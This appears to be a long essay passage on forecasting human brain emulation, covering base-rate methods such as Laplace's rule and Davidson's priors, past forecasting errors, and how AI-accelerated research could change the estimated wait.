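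Forecasts also usually lack a baseline to compare them with. Anyone who had predicted every January since 1950 that nobody would emulate a human brain that year would have a perfect record, whether they believed emulation was thirty years away or a thousand. We couldn't use their records to decide whose date to trust.

*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) avoided several of these problems. It analyzed probabilities that people had given in 1988 and 1997 for events within 5, 10 and 25 years. The questions concerned things that rarely change, such as which countries have nuclear weapons and where national borders run. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on topics where specialists had no advantage even in the short run.

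These results suggest that specialists' long-range forecasts deserve more trust in fields where specialists can already predict the next few years. Neuroscientists could test themselves on questions such as how many neurons can be recorded at once by 2030, or when a mouse connectome will be finished. Doing well would be some reason to trust their later dates. But Tetlock and colleagues studied politics over 25 years, and borders can change without anyone first solving a scientific problem, so their results apply only loosely to emulation.

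A commenter on the LessWrong version of Muehlhauser's review, also titled *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, rightly objects to treating this as a yes-or-no question. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead because they know the laws that govern it and nothing people do will change it. Human emulation is close to the opposite case, since both the science and the effort are unknown.

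### Predictions of artificial intelligence

Forecasts of human-level AI are the closest historical parallel to forecasts of emulation, since people have made them for decades without knowing how it would be built. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analyzed 95 dated predictions made since 1950. More than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they were made. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions resembled non-experts', but Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts later traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, and they agreed.

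The early predictions in that collection gave dates that were clearly too soon, but later predictions may not have. A forecast of 15 to 25 years made in 2012 gives a date between 2027 and 2037, which no longer looks optimistic. If forecasters keep putting an event 20 years away for half a century, they aren't learning much from the passing years, but this doesn't show how far away the event is.

More recently, AI researchers have made large errors in the other direction. In a 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues asked them when AI would do as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics contest for undergraduates. The median estimate was about 34 years, or around 2050. In November 2025, about nine years after the survey, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, in which the best human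 score was 90.

Specialists in the field made this error when predicting a well-defined event. They were off by roughly the factor of three used earlier to illustrate the uncertainty in Kaufman's inputs. If an estimate of 250 years for human emulation were too long by a similar ratio, the true wait would be about 66 years.

### The flying machine

On October 7, 1903, an aircraft built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, fell into the Potomac River on takeoff. Two days later, a *New York Times* editorial called "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly" estimated that mathematicians and mechanics might develop a machine that really flew in "one million to ten million years," but the Wright brothers flew 69 days after the editorial appeared.

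The editorial calculated its number, though not very seriously. It supposed that evolution might need a thousand years to make a bird with rudimentary wings fly well, and ten thousand if the bird had to grow wings from nothing. It then assumed that people would need a million to ten million years. In effect, it multiplied the time for birds by a thousand, without any reason for choosing that factor. Kaufman's calculation has the same form, but it starts with the time for the worm and uses a difficulty ratio of 100. Kaufman did give reasons for thinking that emulating a human brain was harder, and allowed for faster progress later.

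The editorial writer also looked at the wrong evidence. Langley's failure showed only that one design didn't work. By the time the editorial appeared, the Wrights had measured the lift of different wing shapes in a wind tunnel, made hundreds of controlled glides, and built an engine and propellers. They were assembling a powered airplane at their camp in North Carolina. A forecaster who knew this would have predicted powered flight within a few years.

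But even people close to the work could be badly wrong. Wilbur Wright later confessed that in 1901, after a disappointing season of gliding, he had told his brother that people wouldn't fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years later, so his estimate was too long by a factor of about 25, whereas the planning fallacy would have made it too short. A forecaster discouraged by a project can evidently be as wrong as one who has just planned it.

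### Why nobody has tested forecasts of centuries

Researchers can score a fifty-year forecast only if someone made it by 1976. Few people then wrote down precise long-range predictions with probabilities, and many of those who did used wording that was open to interpretation. Many of the organizations that might have kept the records no longer exist. Forecasters also have little reason to be careful about dates that fall after their death.

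Even a good archive of forecasts would have to be large to show whether the probabilities were right. Suppose a forecaster gave each of 20 inventions a 10% chance of arriving within a century, and so expected two to arrive. If the true chance was 20% each, there would still be a 21% chance that no more than two arrived. So even after a hundred years, we might not notice that the probabilities were wrong by a factor of two.

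We can't work out how often estimates of centuries fail by counting the famous examples. A breakthrough can refute a 300-year forecast at any time, but the forecast can't be confirmed until the 300 years have passed. The only such forecasts from the past century that have been settled are therefore the failures. The editorial about the flying machine is famous because it was so badly wrong. If someone in 1903 said that travel to another star was 300 years away, that forecast may turn out to be excellent, but it can't be counted as a success until 2203.

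The years since Kaufman's post have provided almost no evidence either way. If the median wait for human emulation were 250 years, with the same chance of success every year, the chance of seeing no emulation in the fifteen years after 2011 would have been 96%. If the median were 50 years, the chance would have been 81%. The absence of an emulation therefore favors the longer estimate by a ratio of only about 1.2 to 1.

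## How to state an estimate when the route is unknown

We can't yet check an estimate of centuries against the outcome, so for now we can only judge it by how the forecaster reached it. A forecaster should name the event being forecast, the rate of progress they started from, and the facts about brains that made them adjust it. They should also say how fast they expect research to go, how likely it is that emulation never happens, and what would change their mind. In 2011 Kaufman gave a starting rate and five facts, but no test for a human upload and no probability that one would never happen. We can build an example that includes all six items. Its numbers are illustrative, but each comes with a reason that a critic could dispute.

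### The event

We can adapt Kaufman's test for worms to people. A dying volunteer answers a thousand questions about private memories, and an independent panel seals the answers. After the volunteer's death, a team scans the preserved brain and builds a model from the scan. The team may not see the answers or any of the volunteer's letters, messages or recordings. The forecast comes true if the model answers at least 80% as many questions correctly as the volunteer did on a retest, learns new facts at a normal human rate, and keeps doing both for thirty days of simulated time.

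The ban on personal records keeps the team from passing with a chatbot that only imitates the volunteer. The thirty days matter because a model whose connections never change might behave plausibly for a minute and then fail. The panel would also have to confirm that the answers come from simulated neurons.

A looser test would make the estimated date much earlier. Schons has suggested, on optimistic assumptions, that the first human emulation could arrive by the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars, though it could take 20 to 50 years longer. But he probably meant a generic human brain with fixed connections, which wouldn't know any of the volunteer's answers.

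The forecaster must also define "never", since nobody can observe that something never happens. Here it means that no upload has passed the test by the year 3000.

### What years of failure can tell us

A forecaster who knows only how long people have been trying can start with Laplace's rule of succession. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used it to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. The rule assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first trial every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n failures, the next trial has a 1/(n + 2) chance of succeeding. The chance that the next m trials all fail is

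(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1)

Almost everything cancels, which leaves (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one success is therefore m/(n + m + 1).

If each year since 1986 counts as a failed attempt to emulate the worm, n is 40, and the chance of success in the next ten years is 10/51, or about 20%. The chance of success within 41 years is 50%.

*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) examines a pattern very close to this one, in which things that have lasted a long time tend to last longer. A book that has been in print for three hundred years, for example, will probably outlast one that has been in print for three. In one version of the effect, the median time remaining always equals the time elapsed. The worm has gone 40 years without being emulated, so under this version it would have a one-half chance of going at least another 40, a one-third chance of at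 least another 80, and a one-quarter chance of at least another 120.

The astrophysicist Richard Gott reached the same rule by a different argument. He reasoned that we are as likely to be in the first half of a wait as in the second, unless we have evidence that we live at a special time.

Ord explains why the expected wait grows with each year of failure even if the problem gets no harder. We don't know the yearly chance of success, and each failure is evidence against the higher values, so the longer we wait, the more likely it is that the problem was hard from the beginning.

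Neither rule can produce a median of 350 years from the failures so far, because that would require failed attempts going back 350 years, to 1676. Counting from 1986, the chance that emulating the worm will take more than another 350 years is 40/390, or about 10%.

### Where the rules go wrong

For a human emulation, the estimate depends heavily on when the forecaster starts counting. If the count starts in 1952, when Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published their equations for how a nerve cell fires, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of human emulation by the end of 2100. Starting in 2007, when Sandberg and Bostrom held their workshop, raises the chance to 79%. The later date gives a higher probability because it leaves out 55 years of failure, although hardly anyone was trying to emulate a human brain in those years.

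The physicist Carlton Caves rejects Gott's reasoning. He argues in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) that we can't predict how long something will last from when we happen to observe it. He would use Gott's rule only for things with no identifiable time scales, and emulation has several. For instance, nobody has finished mapping a mouse's brain, and imaging a human one would take years even with thousands of microscopes. Yet Laplace's rule, counting from 2007, gives a 5% chance that someone will emulate a human next year.

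In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) wanted to estimate when AI could do virtually any mental task as well as a person. Davidson traces much of the trouble with Laplace's rule to what it assumes before the first trial. Applied to a new research project, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% in the first ten, which is too high for any ambitious project. Counting in months instead of years raises the ten-year chance to 99%.

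The length of a trial matters much less after a long run of failures. Monthly trials give a 20% chance of success with the worm in the next ten years, and five-year trials give 18%. But the unreasonable optimism at the start still inflates the estimate, especially when the count of trials begins as recently as 2007.

Davidson solves this by choosing a lower chance of success for the first year. If that chance is 1/N, then after n years of failure the chance of success in the next m years is m/(N + n + m − 1), and the median further wait is N + n − 1 years. Laplace's rule is the case N = 2. The table applies these formulas to human emulation.

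| Chance in the first year | By 2100, counting from 1952 | By 2100, counting from 2007 | Median further wait, counting from 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 79% | 20 years |
| 1 in 50 | 38% | 52% | 68 years |
| 1 in 100 | 30% | 39% | 118 years |
| 1 in 300 | 17% | 19% | 318 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 7% | 1,018 years |

The starting date matters less when the forecaster assigns a lower chance of success to the first year, because someone who didn't expect quick success learns little when it doesn't happen.

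The table also shows what a forecaster must believe to get a median of 350 years. Counting from 2007, the first-year chance has to be about 1 in 330, so the forecaster must already have thought in 2007 that reaching an even chance of success would take more than three centuries. The 19 years of failure since then add only 19 years to the median. Davidson similarly concluded that a very low probability for AI would have to come mainly from a belief, held before the research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years. Kaufman's estimate therefore needs independent support for its difficulty ratio of 100, since the slow progress so far can't provide it.

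### Choosing a starting rate

A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a LessWrong summary of Davidson's method, objected that it makes no sense to talk about a "first trial," let alone give it a probability. The objection is fair for emulation, since nobody tried to emulate a human in 2007. But the first-year chance is easier to judge when we convert it to a longer period. In Davidson's method, a first-year chance of 1 in 100 means an even chance of success within the first 99 years, which we can compare with how long other technologies took.

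Davidson lists 11 ambitious technologies and discoveries that scientific fields set out to achieve, which took a median of 75 years. If human emulation were typical of that list, the median wait from 2026 would be 94 years. But everything on the list succeeded, so the list makes such projects look easier than they are. If we allow for this by assuming a 1 in 100 chance of success in the first year, the median wait becomes 118 years. Davidson adjusted more for the same bias. He thought 1 in 300 was a conservative figure for AI, which would give emulation a median wait of 318 years. Anyone who thinks emulation is unusually hard even for an ambitious technology could defend that estimate.

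Davidson's forecast for AI also shows that a forecaster who relies only on a starting rate can miss a breakthrough that people in the field see coming. His central estimate in 2021 was an 8% chance by 2036. Five years later, prominent forecasters think AI will probably reach the same milestone within a few years. Davidson had deliberately left out evidence about how close researchers were, and meant his figure as a starting point that other evidence could change.

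Counting years also treats a year in which hundreds of people worked on a problem the same as one in which nobody did. Davidson therefore tried counting researchers' work. As an invented example, suppose people had spent 100 person-years on emulating the worm by 2026. Counting calendar years gives a 20% chance of success over the next ten years, however many people work on it. Counting each person-year as a trial gives a team of 50 an 83% chance over the same period and one person a 9% chance.

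But the 50th researcher probably adds less than the first. Davidson allows for this by counting each 1% increase in total effort as one trial. If we start the count at one person-year, the team's chance falls to 28% and the lone researcher's to 2%. So the forecast for the worm depends more on whether anyone funds the work, and on how much each added researcher helps, than on the 40 years since 1986.

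### Room for "never"

Under Laplace's rule, emulation is certain to happen eventually, however long the run of failures. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) describes a version that gives some initial probability to the hypothesis that it never happens. If that probability starts at one half, n failures raise it to (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 40 years without a worm emulation, the probability that one never happens would be 98%.

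That is hard to believe about an animal with 302 neurons. The number is so high because the alternative to "never" is still Laplace's original assumption, which made success likely in the first year or two. Forty failures are very unlikely on that assumption, so almost all the probability moves to "never." The effect nearly disappears with a more reasonable alternative. Suppose that in 2007 a forecaster gave a 20% chance that no human upload would ever happen, and otherwise used a first-year chance of 1 in 100. The 19 years without an upload since then would raise the chance of "never" only to 23%.

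The probability of "never" must therefore be based on reasons emulation might not happen rather than on a count of failures. Emulation might depend on details that preserved tissue doesn't retain, governments might ban it, civilization might collapse, or people might lose interest. Brains are physical objects that already do what an emulation would have to do, which is a reason to doubt that emulation is impossible, but it doesn't show that anyone can copy one. The median neuroscientist surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues gave a 62% chance that an emulation could in theory reproduce an animal's memories, which would support a figure for "never" of nearly 40%. Someone more confident about the physics might say 20%.

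### Adding what is known about brains

A starting rate of 1 in 100 gives an 8% chance of human emulation in the next ten years. This is much too high if research continues at its ordinary pace. Nobody has uploaded a worm, and nobody can reliably tell from preserved tissue how a neuron behaves. A team would probably want to test its methods on a mouse before scanning a person's brain, since scanning destroys the brain and any molecule the scan missed might be impossible to recover.

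A lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, can keep the median at about 120 years while putting less probability on the early years. With a standard deviation of 1 on that scale, about two-thirds of the probability lies between 44 and 326 years. The chance of success within ten years falls to 0.6%, and the chance within twenty years falls from 14% to 4%.

The surveyed neuroscientists' median date for emulating a human brain was 2125, which is 99 years away, so a median of 120 years is slightly more cautious. The curve is also much wider than the typical respondent's, with 80% of its probability between 33 and 432 years, because a forecaster who doesn't know which scientific problem will take longest can't justify a narrower range.

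This curve describes emulation if people go on doing neuroscience at roughly the present speed.

### Faster research

A reader of Kaufman's 2011 post asked whether the estimate allowed for improvements in human thinking along the way, and Kaufman replied that it didn't. That simplification was reasonable in 2011 but is much harder to defend now, because AI is already speeding up some kinds of research and may soon do far more.

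In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect that 2027 will bring an AI that a company would rather rely on than a team of the world's best human AI researchers. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

Lifland and colleagues now estimate that AI is making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model gave under a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November 2026. This quick revision is a good reason to take fast research seriously, but also a reason not to build a forecast for emulation around one exact year. Lifland and colleagues also want companies and governments to pause or slow the development of such AI. If that happens, neuroscience could stay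 closer to its ordinary pace for longer.

An AI that outperforms every AI researcher would not immediately know how a mouse's neurons store a memory. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, guessed that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. In his view, a small number of discoveries drive most of that progress. These are often new tools for measuring or changing living things, and scientists could have made many of them years earlier. For example, scientists began using CRISPR, a bacterial defense system, to edit genes about 25 years after first learning of it.

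Amodei thought uploading was almost certainly possible in principle, but that technical and social obstacles would probably delay it beyond the 5-to-10-year period even with powerful AI. His caution is notable because he leads an AI company and so has reasons to be optimistic about AI. His view is also compatible with Kaufman's estimate, since a wait of 350 years would become 35 if AI sped up the work tenfold.

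Amodei expects a factor of ten rather than a hundred because research involves waiting. Cells take days or weeks to grow, and animal experiments can take months. Engineers need time to design and build microscopes and laboratories. Scientists can run many experiments at once, but not when one depends on the result of another.

A 2026 LessWrong post gives estimates of how long emulation would still take if superintelligent AI had removed every delay that better thinking could remove. Its author worked with the AI model Claude and calls the figures rough. Researchers would need 3 to 12 months to learn the rules by which neurons compute and change, because neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature. Testing the method on a mouse would take another 2 to 4 months, and scanning the human brain 2 to 4 more. The author estimates a total of roughly six months if nearly everything works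 the first time, but thinks it could easily take more than a year.

According to the analysis, finishing the scan in a year would take an estimated 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 people to process the tissue. The number of experiments on neurons is even less certain. Nobody knows whether an emulation needs closer to a million, which might cost $100 million, or a hundred million, which might cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

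These estimates are useful as a minimum. They describe how long the known steps would take if they were funded and worked on the first or second attempt. They can't include requirements whose importance nobody has recognized yet, as was once true of the worm's chemical signals outside the synapses.

We can make a cruder estimate that allows for such surprises. Let T be the wait at the ordinary pace, and let s be the share of it that goes into experiments, tissue preparation and construction. If AI speeds up this physical work by a factor c and everything else by a factor a, the new wait is

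T × [(1 − s)/a + s/c]

Suppose T is 120 years and half of it is physical work. If AI makes that half twice as fast and the rest a hundred times faster, the wait is 30 + 0.6 years, or about 31 years. Making the thinking a thousand times faster would save only about another half a year. If people and robots could do the physical work ten times faster instead of twice, the wait would fall to 6.6 years. So once AI is very good at thinking, the wait depends mostly on how much of the laboratory work people can automate or run in parallel. Nobody has measured that for emulation, and 30 years is a reasonable middle value with a wide margin on either side.

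The AI that makes emulation easier may also make it less useful. The LessWrong analysis estimates that running one human emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, far more than using AI for the same mental work. Companies would then have little reason to pay for the project. Some people would still want it in the hope of surviving death, and a few could probably afford it. But a forecaster who puts more weight on fast research might reasonably put somewhat more on "never" as well.

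### Combining the scenarios

The forecast now has three parts. If research is fast, the median wait is 30 years. If it continues at its ordinary pace, the median is 120 years. Both curves are lognormal, with a standard deviation of 1 on the logarithmic scale. In the remaining cases, no human upload ever passes the test. The chance of success within t years is

P(t) = w₁ × Φ(ln(t/30)) + w₂ × Φ(ln(t/120))

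Here w₁ and w₂ are the probabilities of fast and ordinary research, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The probability of "never" is 1 − w₁ − w₂.

Two forecasters might reasonably disagree about these weights. One gives 40% to fast research, 40% to the ordinary pace and 20% to "never." The other, more doubtful about both AI and emulation, gives 20%, 40% and 40%. The last column of the table uses the first forecaster's weights but replaces the ordinary-pace median of 120 years with Kaufman's 350.

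| Human upload by the end of | Weights 40/40/20 | Weights 20/40/40 | Weights 40/40/20, ordinary median 350 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 6% | 3% | 5% |
| 2051 | 19% | 11% | 17% |
| 2076 | 35% | 22% | 29% |
| 2100 | 45% | 29% | 35% |
| 2126 | 53% | 35% | 40% |
| 2226 | 67% | 47% | 50% |
| Ever | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Median wait | about 90 years | about 240 years | about 195 years |

The probabilities for 2036 are probably too high. They come almost entirely from the fast scenario, which assigns a 14% chance of success in the next ten years even though nobody has built the microscopes for a human scan. A careful forecaster could move most of that probability into the 2040s and 2050s without changing the later rows.

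The two forecasters differ by only 18 percentage points on whether emulation will happen within a century. Reporting only their medians would make the disagreement look much larger, because one median is 90 years away, in the early 22nd century, and the other is 240 years away, in the second half of the 23rd. The doubtful forecaster's median is so late because they give a 40% chance that emulation never happens, so 50 of the remaining 60 percentage points have to accumulate before the median is reached.

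Forecasts with the same median can also give different chances of human emulation within a century. A single lognormal curve with the same width and a median of 240 years gives a 19% chance, compared with the doubtful forecaster's 35%. Someone deciding whether to pay for brain preservation, or a government deciding whether to prepare laws on uploading, would need to know which curve an estimate of "about 240 years" comes from.

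The last column is the most relevant to Kaufman's claim. A forecaster who expects human emulation to take 350 years at the ordinary pace of research should still give it a 40% chance within a century if they think there is a 40% chance that AI will speed up the work this much. Anyone who says that emulation is "probably hundreds of years away" therefore has to argue both that brains are very complicated and that faster research is unlikely or wouldn't help much.

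A single number leaves all of this out, so a forecaster should give the probability for several dates and for "never." Instead of "about 90 years," the first forecaster could write: "I give a human upload that passes this test a 19% chance by 2051, 45% by 2100 and 67% by 2226, with a 20% chance that it never happens. I assume a 40% chance that AI greatly speeds up neuroscience." This takes only two sentences, and people can start checking it in 2051.

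### What would change the forecast

The forecaster should decide in advance which findings would change these numbers, and by how much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly recommends that governments planning for advanced AI choose concrete, observable events that would trigger a reassessment, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. That would be a reason to reconsider the weight on fast research, but for emulation it is better to watch whether neuroscience itself speeds up.

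A complete map of a mouse's brain could be one such sign, because it requires a lot of physical work as well as better software. Suppose the forecaster with 40/40/20 weights gives the map a 70% chance of being finished by the end of 2031 if research is fast, and a 30% chance otherwise. If it is finished by then, the weight on fast research should rise from 40% to 61%. If it isn't, the weight should fall to 22%. Assuming that the map matters only as evidence of how fast research is, the chance of human emulation by 2126 would rise from 53% to 65% if the map is finished on time and fall to 42% if it isn't.

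Other findings would affect the ordinary-pace curve. Its median of 120 years should fall if laboratories learned to predict how neurons behave from preserved tissue, and the predictions still worked on cell types they hadn't studied. An upload of a trained worm should also lower the median, particularly if the team worked from preserved tissue. The median should rise if every new cell type needed its own years of experiments. The probability of "never" should rise if researchers found that long-term memories depend on something that preservation destroys.

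A lack of news can also be informative, but only if people are working on the problem. Suppose that by 2035 AI has outperformed human experts for several years, and well-funded laboratories have used it to try to emulate a worm and failed. The forecaster should then put much less weight on the possibility of fast research. To tell such a failure from neglect, the forecaster should record how much money and work go into emulation each year, along with the results.
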